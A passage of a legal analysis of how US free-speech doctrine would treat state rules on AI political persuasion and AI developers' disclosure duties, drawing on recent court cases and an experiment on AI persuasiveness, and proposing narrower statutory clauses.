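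The plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known case on the question, made a similar argument. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, she cited a case in which a federal appeals court refused to consider whether a city had infringed the free speech of a talking cat named Blackie. The judges said that a cat is not a person and that Blackie could speak for himself in any case.

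Mark and Scher take a middle position in which First Amendment protection depends on how people use the model. They expect courts to protect text that a person creates using a model as a tool, even if it differs from what the person had in mind, but they doubt that courts will treat the model as a speaker in its own right. They consider listeners' rights perhaps the most compelling argument for protection, though they note that a sound, such as a tree falling, is not speech just because somebody hears it. They analyze a model's software separately from its output, and think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms because engineers write, read and discuss them. It probably does not protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they instruct a machine and express nothing to people.

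In her concurrence in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett was similarly unsure whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine what is hateful. By contrast, an algorithm that removes posts because the owners dislike a certain message carries out the owners' choice.

*Garcia* left open whether a language model's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of the case, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss it on free-speech grounds and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* recounts. She did agree that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output,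 according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts the ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The judge in that case applied ordinary libel law, which makes most sense if the output is speech of some kind.

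The dispute has limited bearing on the persuasion clause. Salib's argument is most convincing when nobody intended the message, but the clause covers only models that somebody has optimised to change political opinions. A developer that trains a model to turn users against rent control intends the model's message in roughly the way that a campaign intends what its paid canvassers say. The argument fits better when a model shifts users' opinions although nobody designed it to, but that case is closer to gradual disempowerment and the clause doesn't cover it. Drafters should therefore assume that the clause regulates speech.

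### Why a rule about political persuasion is content-based

Laws that apply to speech because of its topic or message are content-based and usually face strict scrutiny. The persuasion clause applies only to politics, so a developer could legally offer a model optimised to change people's opinions about olive oil.

The state might reply that the clause regulates product design rather than speech. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 31, 2026) makes that reply hard to sustain. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from any practice that "attempts" to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law as it applied to her. The lower courts treated her sessions as professional conduct that happened to involve speech, and they refused her an injunction. The Supreme Court disagreed, 8–1. It held that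 the law regulated Chiles's speech because she only talks to her clients, and that calling the talk a "treatment" did not turn it into conduct. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and, as SCOTUSblog reports, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

A chatbot, similarly, only produces text for its users, whatever its developer optimised it for. The Court did recognise two kinds of law that burden speech only incidentally. One restricts speech closely tied to a crime, such as an offer to sell contraband. The other restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, such as a ban on outdoor fires that also prevents someone from burning a flag. The persuasion clause is neither kind, because changing one's mind about politics is legal and the clause exists entirely because of the message's effect on its audience.

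*Chiles* leaves states one possible argument, which is that a law is viewpoint-neutral. Colorado's law favoured a side, because it let counsellors support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but wrote separately that a more viewpoint-neutral law might present a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). The persuasion clause covers persuasion in every direction, so a state could claim that kind of neutrality. A developer would answer that the clause isn't neutral, because it lets a model confirm a user's opinion but not change it. Even if the state won on neutrality, the clause would still be content-based and would apply to political speech, where courts are sceptical of such rules.

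*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is even closer to the state's worry. Pharmacies in Vermont sold records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont restricted the practice, partly because tailored pitches were so good at changing what doctors prescribed. The Supreme Court struck the law down six to three, saying that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". Under that reasoning, a state will struggle to stop developers from training models to persuade voters.

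### How persuasive the models are

Under strict scrutiny, the state needs evidence of a serious problem, and the best evidence on AI persuasion is recent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

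In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the shift in agreement compared with people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

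The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

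| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual who did better than the AI. Among participants who had opposed the position they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

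The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

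A fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by under 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations in the fourth experiment.

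### What the evidence could justify

These experiments are good evidence by the standards of free-speech cases. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation between games and aggression. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a comparison between that case and today's chatbot lawsuits. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people to conversations at random, so they can show that the AI changed people's opinions. They cannot show that the change was a harm, and the state would have to name an interest that makes it one.

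Their paper suggests that a legislature might reasonably have an interest in preventing a few actors from holding too much persuasive power. Persuasive AI could strengthen whoever can afford the best systems, such as large companies, campaigns and governments. Even if every campaign had equal access, influence could pass to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

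The Supreme Court has rejected equalising influence over elections as a reason for restricting speech. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned a federal law that limited what a person could independently spend to support or oppose a candidate to $1,000 a year. Its defenders said the limit would help equalise people's ability to influence elections. The Court struck it down, saying that restricting the speech of some people to enhance the relative voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". It upheld limits on donations to candidates, but only because large donations can corrupt them. In 1990 the Court let Michigan restrict corporate campaign spending because of the distorting effect of accumulated wealth, but it overruled that decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010).

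Suppose a landlords' association pays for a model to argue against a rent-control measure in conversations with two million voters, while the tenants' union has forty volunteers. Under *Buckley*, the state may not limit the association's use of the model to make the two sides' influence more equal. *Moody* applies the same principle to technology companies. Texas and Florida had restricted how large social media platforms moderate content, because legislators believed the platforms suppressed conservative views. The Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but a majority said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

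Broadcasting law probably gives states little support for regulating what AI models say. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made radio and television stations cover both sides of public issues, because there were too few frequencies for everybody who wanted one. The Court refused to extend that reasoning to newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Florida had given candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them, and the law's defenders argued that a handful of owners controlled most of the press and that starting a rival paper cost too much. The Court described that argument at length but struck the law down unanimously. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, but that barrier resembles the cost of a printing press more than a shortage of frequencies. States have more freedom to regulate company ownership than company speech.

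The state could still invoke another interest, protecting voters from "undue influence". The Supreme Court has recognised this interest as compelling, and in 1992 it upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place on that basis. But the Court relied on a long history of intimidation and fraud at the polls. Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who volunteered for a conversation and changed their minds after reading arguments, which is how persuasion is supposed to work. The state would have a better case if it could show that the AI bypassed their judgement. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which suggests this but falls well short of proving it.

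The findings best support the interest in preventing deception. That interest would justify a rule about false statements, but a model can comply with such a rule and still persuade millions of people with true statements.

The size of the effect is a further problem. None of the experiments measured how anybody voted or tested what happens when both sides have an AI. The state could argue that even a small lasting shift might decide a close election, but 1.9 points on a scale of agreement is not 1.9 percent of the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is, and few people outside a paid survey spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

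### The election-deepfake cases

Courts have already tested laws against deceptive political AI, and the results show that a state can lose even after it proves a compelling interest. The courts start from *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and federal prosecutors charged him under a law against such lies. The Supreme Court struck the law down. No single opinion had a majority, but six justices agreed that the First Amendment gives some protection even to deliberate lies. The state can still punish fraud, defamation and perjury, which generally involve harm beyond the lie itself.

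California's AB 2839 of 2024 prohibited "materially deceptive" audio and video about candidates, officials and voting. A group of satirists challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), and Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down, though he accepted that the state had a compelling interest. He cited both research on how deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) affect voters and robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary.

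The law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that made one look better, which the judge called viewpoint discrimination. It did not qualify as a fraud law because it didn't require that anyone had relied on the fake or suffered an injury. Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, which invited malicious lawsuits. California had also not shown that less restrictive options, such as existing defamation law, fact-checking and public education, would fail. The judge also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

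A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove such content. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the judge blocked it under Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. California appealed. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the satirists, says it argued in March 2026 that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025), the company that runs the social network X brought a similar challenge to a Minnesota law that criminalizes spreading certain deepfakes before an election.

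*Kohls* is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts. It is still a bad sign for the persuasion clause, because California had the stronger justification of trying to stop fakes.

### Testing the persuasion clause

A court applying strict scrutiny would probably start with the breadth of the clause, which has no exception for users who want their opinions challenged. A student could not use a model built to argue the other side of a debate, and a public-health charity could not offer one designed to win over people who oppose vaccine mandates. Earlier experiments cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, many of which are political. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court gave weight to the clients' consent to the conversation.

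The clause also leaves out a good deal that should concern a state worried about political influence. It covers developers, so a campaign that instructed a general-purpose model to argue against rent control might escape, even though Hackenburg and colleagues got their results largely with such instructions. It does not cover television advertising or human canvassers. Courts treat gaps like these as a sign that a law does not really serve the interest the state claims.

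In the experiments, the AI lost its advantage when it had to write short messages slowly, so a state could cap the length and speed of a chatbot's replies without regulating their content. A content-neutral rule faces only intermediate scrutiny. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court used that test to uphold New York City's control over the sound volume at concerts in Central Park. But a cap on every conversation would slow down people who use chatbots to write software or translate contracts, and it would burden far more speech than the problem requires. A cap only on political conversations would again be content-based. *Buckley* is also an obstacle here, since the Court objected to spending limits partly because they reduce the quantity of political speech.

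As written, the persuasion clause would almost certainly fail. It could survive if courts held that model output is not speech even when a developer designs it to persuade, but *Garcia* falls far short of that holding. A federal law would fare no better than a state law, since the First Amendment limits both Congress and the states. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but the EU has different rules on free expression.

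### Narrower clauses that might survive

*Kohls* offers a starting point for a redraft, because the judge suggested limiting the law to false speech that causes a legally recognised harm, or to demonstrably false claims about how to vote:

> No one may use a model to obtain money or property by a statement of fact that they know to be false, or to make a statement that they know to be false about when, where or how to vote.

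The First Amendment poses little obstacle to this clause. It has never protected fraud, and the Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. But ordinary fraud law already covers much of the clause's first half. The word "know" also creates a gap peculiar to AI. A model can produce a false statistic without anyone telling it to, in which case no person knew that the statement was false. Adding "or recklessly disregard whether it is false" would cover a campaign that keeps using a model after learning that it often produces false statements.

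A second clause would deal with models that pass as human:

> No one may use a model to converse with a person while misleading that person into believing that it is human.

California has had a narrower law of this kind since 2019. It prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale, and anyone who discloses the bot complies. The clause above doesn't mention votes or sales, because a rule that covers every subject looks less like a rule about content. A challenger could cite the Supreme Court's protection of anonymous political leaflets, but the clause lets users and campaigns stay anonymous as long as they don't pretend the software is a person. Whether courts would uphold the clause also depends on the law of mandatory disclosure. Even if they upheld it, it might achieve little, since Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier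 research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Impersonation of a particular person is easier to prohibit:

> No one may use a model to pose as a public official, a candidate or an election office with intent to make people act on the message.

The lead opinion in *Alvarez* accepted laws against impersonating federal officers because those laws protect government processes. A ban on impersonating candidates with the intent that listeners act on the belief that the candidate is really speaking would cover the New Hampshire robocalls but not satire. The ban would be hardest to defend for candidates who hold no office, because impersonating them does not interfere with any government process. Requiring that somebody actually relied on the message would bring the ban closer to a fraud law.

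A legislature has much more freedom when the persuader is the state itself:

> No public body may use a model to influence how residents vote.

The First Amendment protects people from the government and does not generally give a state agency rights against its own legislature. A state can therefore forbid its agencies from using chatbots to campaign, as long as officials remain free to speak as private citizens. Such a ban would cover one of the more worrying forms of power concentration, in which a government uses persuasive models to stay in office. A state legislature could not impose the ban on federal agencies, but Congress could.

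The remaining clause is aimed at developers that secretly tilt what their models say on a sponsor's behalf:

> No developer may describe a model as independent or impartial if it has trained or instructed the model to favour an undisclosed sponsor.

This law punishes a false statement about a product, and states may ban misleading commercial claims without meeting strict scrutiny. A court would only have to find out whether a sponsor existed and whether the developer hid it. It would not have to decide whether the model's politics are balanced, which *Moody* would make legally risky. If the landlords' association secretly paid a developer to make its "impartial" assistant argue against rent control, the clause would apply. A developer could avoid the clause by never claiming to be impartial, and the state would have to require disclosure to close that gap. The law would also let a developer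 offer a model that it openly advertises as opposing rent control, even if most of the state's voters used it every day.

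## Requiring developers to report on diffuse harms

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers mainly through disclosure, so a drafter who wants to cover diffuse harms might add another report. But the First Amendment also limits laws that force companies to say things they would rather not say. The report clause would do this by requiring yearly counts of automated work and an assessment of power, though it looks safer than the persuasion clause because it bans nothing.

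### How courts sort compelled speech

Compelled speech is speech the state requires someone to make, including statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they had collected went to charity. The Court applied a demanding test even though many donors would have wanted that figure, and it pointed out that the state could publish the figures itself.

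Businesses get less protection when they describe what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. A state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Most consumer labels pass this test easily.

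A required commercial statement faces intermediate scrutiny if it is controversial. In *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the National Association of Wheat Growers and others challenged a cancer warning that California wanted on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate. An international research agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. The Ninth Circuit held that the warning failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California had less burdensome ways to spread its message than making the growers deliver it.

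Strict scrutiny applies when the required speech is not commercial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about the state's free and low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 for the centres. It held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial topic.

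The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, California had required social media companies to report how their terms of service define and address hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, along with statistics on the posts they had flagged in each. The court held that these duties probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on contested political questions. The ruling matters for the report clause because even a count can reveal an opinion if people disagree about what belongs in the category.

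Oregon had more success defending its drug-price reporting law in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The law applies to drugs that cost at least $100 for a month or a shorter course of treatment, and whose price rose by 10 percent or more in a year. Manufacturers must tell a state agency their costs, revenue and profit, and the factors behind the price rise. The court classified all of this information as commercial speech about particular products on sale, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

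The demand for reasons was the contentious part. Judge Carlos Bea accepted that Oregon could require figures such as prices and sales revenue, but he would have applied strict scrutiny to what he called the pricing strategy requirement. The manufacturers' association, PhRMA (2026), petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case.

### Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

The closest precedents for the report clause are two California climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth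 Circuit* (2026).

SB 253 divides emissions into three scopes. For a large bakery company, Scope 1 would cover emissions from the gas its ovens burn, and Scope 2 would cover emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 would cover emissions from sources it neither owns nor controls, such as its wheat suppliers' tractors and the trucks of the supermarkets that sell its bread.

Business groups sued over both laws, and a trial judge refused to block either one. On November 9, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to reverse part of that decision.

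The panel allowed Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting to continue. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, classified these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to potential investors. She compared them to product warnings. The law also did not make companies accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

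Under intermediate scrutiny, the majority accepted that California had substantial interests in informing investors and reducing emissions. It credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under similar mandatory reporting. It rejected a third interest, preventing misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the state had not shown that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people.

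The Scope 3 reporting requirement probably fails strict scrutiny. The majority applied that test because Scope 3 reporting concerns "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", which it said is too far removed from the company's own operations to count as commercial speech. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers and customers or rely on estimates such as industry averages, and the majority thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement. California could have encouraged voluntary reports or produced its own estimates. The state also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

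This part of the ruling removes most of what SB 253 was meant to reveal. Carbon accounting firms estimate that Scope 3 emissions make up 70 to 90 percent of a company's footprint on average, according to California Political Review's *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253, called it absurd that a company could contract out its emissions and disclaim responsibility for them.

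SB 261 probably fails in its entirety. Companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations in their reports, and to judge how climate change should affect their business strategy. The majority regarded these as subjective judgements on a politically contested subject. Mondaq's *What's Next For SB 253 And SB 261?* reports that California argued at the January hearing that the law requires companies to report what they are doing about climate change, not what they think of climate policy. The judges pressed the state's lawyer on how such loosely defined narrative reports could avoid being political, and the majority was evidently not persuaded.

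According to the National Law Review, Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253. He reasoned that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court adopted his view, Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting could also be blocked.

The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court still has to decide whether Scope 3 can be separated from the rest of SB 253. The law has a severability clause, which should help California. The deadline for asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case was November 23, unless the court extended it. The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* listed no petition as of November 18.

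### How far the climate ruling applies to AI

When a legislature can't trace a harm to a single source, it may ask every large contributor to report its share. This applies to flooding, which no single power station causes, and to people losing influence over their institutions, which no single AI model is likely to cause. The climate laws also separate the kinds of report that a drafter would want about AI.

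| What companies had to report | Ninth Circuit's test | Result | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug prices, costs and reasons for price rises (Oregon) | Intermediate scrutiny | Survived | A developer's prices and its reasons for changing them |
| Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy (SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2) | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably survives | Decisions that a company automates in its own business |
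| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others (SB 253, Scope 3) | Strict scrutiny | Probably fails | Decisions that a developer's customers automate |
| Climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | Strict scrutiny | Probably fails | A developer's assessment of how it affects the distribution of power |
| Definitions of hate speech and similar categories, with counts | Strict scrutiny | Probably fails | Counts of conversations that a developer considers manipulative |

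The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see how much each customer uses it, whereas the bakery can't directly measure the fuel in a supplier's tractor. Usage figures describe the developer's own product and sales, so they are closer to Oregon's drug prices than to Scope 3 emissions. This doesn't apply to models that customers download and run themselves.

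The comparison is too optimistic in other respects. Companies measure emissions in tonnes, using accounting standards that existed long before SB 253, but developers have no agreed way to count tasks. If a model drafts a contract, checks it and emails it to a client, one developer might count one task and another might count three. Investors could not compare the two companies' figures, which would weaken the state's claim that it is informing them.

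California also had studies of the effects of emissions reporting requirements in other places. A state that required reports on automation would have no comparable studies, because it would be among the first to require them. It could still rely on its interest in informing investors and customers, but it would need to show that the figures matter to them. That may not be very difficult when a developer's revenue depends on how much work its models can do.

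### X.AI v. Bonta

A more direct test is under way in *X.AI v. Bonta*, which concerns California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so an illustrator could learn which dataset to check but not necessarily whether it contains a particular drawing.

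xAI, which has separately sued Colorado over its AI Act, argues that the law violates the First Amendment and its intellectual property rights. In March 2026 a federal trial judge in California refused to block enforcement against the company. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

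*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label. It notes that outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could examine it. xAI told the trial court that consumers do not care about training data. If true, this would weaken California's claim to be informing them, though many people ignore ingredient labels until they develop an allergy.

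The Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the oral argument on November 18, 2026, and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Judges' questions don't always predict their votes. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision as of November 28.

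A win for California would make the factual half of the report clause safer, since it would confirm that a state can require developers to disclose at least some facts about how they make their products. It would help the assessment half much less, because AB 2013 only requires developers to disclose what they put into a model and doesn't require their opinions about how the model will affect society.

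### Testing the counts

Part (a) of the report clause requires developers to report how many tasks and decisions their models "took over from people". Suppose a law firm uses a model to summarise 500 old contracts. The model took over 500 tasks if a junior lawyer would otherwise have read the contracts, but none if nobody would have. The developer can't tell which from its own records, and the firm may not know either.

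A developer would therefore have to survey its customers or estimate the number from industry averages. The Ninth Circuit rejected those methods for Scope 3. Part (a) would probably survive for jobs the developer automates among its own staff but fail for jobs its customers automate. Almost all the displaced work happens at customers, so the surviving part would reveal very little.

A better draft would put the duty on the businesses that make the decisions:

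> Each year, every home insurer must publish the number of claims it decided, the number of those decisions that took effect without prior review by a person with authority to change them, and the median time reviewers spent on the rest.

Each insurer would report only on its own operations, using records it already has or could easily keep, so no company would have to estimate what another did. The figures would also describe the product, because people who buy home insurance are paying for the handling of their claims. The state could then add up the insurers' figures. If insurers decided 200,000 claims in a year and reported that 180,000 of those decisions took effect without human review, the state could announce that people no longer review 90 percent of claims.

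An insurer could still evade the count by using two-second reviews, as it could with the earlier limit on automated claims decisions, but it would have to publish how long the reviews took.

Developers could also report facts such as how many business customers they have in each industry and how much those customers pay. Together, the reports would show which industries depend on which developers. The drafter would have to write a separate duty, modeled on the one for insurers, for every industry that matters, each with its own definition of a decision. That is tedious, but it does not raise a new constitutional problem each time.

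### Rewriting the assessment

Part (b) asks each developer to assess how its models affect the distribution of power. It has the same weaknesses as SB 261 and some of its own. SB 261 concerned risks to the company's finances, which investors have an obvious reason to follow, while an assessment of power concerns the developer's effect on everyone else. The developer would have to decide whether it is bad for one company to supply most of a country's courts with AI, or whether cheap legal advice for tenants makes up for it. Reasonable people disagree about these questions along political lines.

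A court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to part (b), and the state would struggle to explain why it could not commission the assessment itself. The First Amendment does not stop a state from publishing its own opinion of a developer. What the state lacks is information, so the redraft asks for that instead:

> Each large developer must report yearly (i) each public body it supplied with a model and the amount that body paid; (ii) the share of its model revenue from its ten largest customers; and (iii) each decision during the year to withdraw a model from a business customer, and the reasons for that decision.

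The first two items are facts about the developer's own sales. Item (iii) resembles Oregon's demand for the factors behind a price rise, because both require a company to explain a commercial decision it has already made. If a developer stops supplying a small company that has just launched a rival product, the developer's stated reason would help officials judge whether it is using its position to remove competitors. Judge Bea's dissent suggests that item (iii) is the riskiest of the three, so it should go in a section of its own.

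The drafter could go a little further by asking whether a developer has studied the question:

> Each large developer must state whether, during the year, it assessed the effect of its models on employment, competition or the control of public bodies.

A developer could truthfully answer "no" without defining power or predicting anything. The drawback is that the developer might stop doing such studies, because answering "yes" would make officials more likely to ask for them.

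A recent case outside the Ninth Circuit shows that even a question this simple can raise legal problems. Oklahoma required proxy advisers, firms that advise shareholders on how to vote at company meetings, to make certain disclosures when they recommended voting against management, including whether the recommendation rested on a written financial analysis. A federal judge blocked the law for two advisers on October 31, 2026, and courts had already blocked similar laws in Kansas, Indiana and Texas, according to Simpson Thacher (2026). Oklahoma's requirement applied only to advisers who took one side, whereas the question for developers would apply to all of them, whatever their views on AI, and would not be attached to any opinion they had expressed.

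Neither redraft makes a developer think about its effect on power, which was the purpose of part (b). People inside the company may understand that effect better than any official who reads its sales figures. A state could still prompt some of this thinking by requiring an assessment in its own contracts, since it has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The requirement would have to relate to what the state is buying. A court system buying a model could reasonably ask how dependent on the supplier it will become, but could not use the contract to demand the developer's opinions about society in general.

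### Whether California's safety frameworks are exposed

Developers could also cite the climate ruling to challenge SB 53's requirement that they publish catastrophic-risk frameworks and assessment summaries. Estimating whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon involves predicting uncertain events, as did the reporting required by SB 261. A developer that considers such risks exaggerated might object to publishing a document that presents them as serious.

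California can answer that a framework mostly describes what a developer does with its own product, and that SB 53 leaves the developer a good deal of freedom to decide what to do. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court said that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible, and an assessment of whether a product could help kill people is fairly close to such a warning. The state also has a much stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors. It should not rely too heavily on the fact that leading developers published frameworks before the law required them, because it made a similar point about voluntary climate reports and still lost on SB 261.

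The descriptive parts of a framework, such as who approves a release and which tests the developer runs, look reasonably safe from legal challenge. The risk assessments are more vulnerable, though less so than SB 261's reports.

This makes it risky to add structural harms by widening the definition of "catastrophic risk". Developers would then have to publish their thresholds for excessive concentration of power and their plans for staying below them. SB 261 failed because it required contested judgements like these, and here they would sit in the same provisions as the duties on weapons and cyberattacks. A challenge to the new requirements could therefore put the existing duties at risk. Separate sections for structural harms would be safer, even if they make the statute longer and less elegant.

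### Whether confidential reports fare better

A drafter might try to avoid these problems by having developers send their reports to a regulator in confidence. California tried this in its Age-Appropriate Design Code. Online businesses had to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessment to the attorney general on request, and the state had to keep it confidential. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the duty was probably unconstitutional because businesses still had to write down their opinions about harmful content, whoever read them.

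The court relied partly on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. In that case too, the state had promised confidentiality.

Confidentiality is more useful when a report contains facts that a company wants to hide from competitors. Oregon's agency normally publishes what drug manufacturers report, but it may withhold trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023 manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to PhRMA, and the agency had not published any of them. The Ninth Circuit rejected PhRMA's claim that the power to publish was an unconstitutional taking of property. A similar rule for AI would make it easier to require developers to report customer names and contract values, although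 they might label nearly everything a trade secret.

Confidential reports can't inform investors and customers, so the state would also lose one of its main justifications, which helped save the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements. It would have to show that the regulator needs the information for its own work. An agency with the power to limit one developer's share of credit or insurance decisions would clearly need confidential figures on those decisions. The need would be much harder to show if the agency only collected developers' views on the distribution of power.

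## Regulating ownership, control and human decision-making

Legislatures have more freedom to decide who may own an AI company, or which decisions people must make themselves, than to regulate a model's output. Courts usually apply only rational-basis review to ownership and decision-making rules, so the state does not have to prove that the harm is real. These rules also suit structural harms because they directly govern who holds control. The main complication is that AI developers will often argue that a limit on their ownership or size is a limit on speech, because their product is largely text.

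### Ownership rules and the First Amendment

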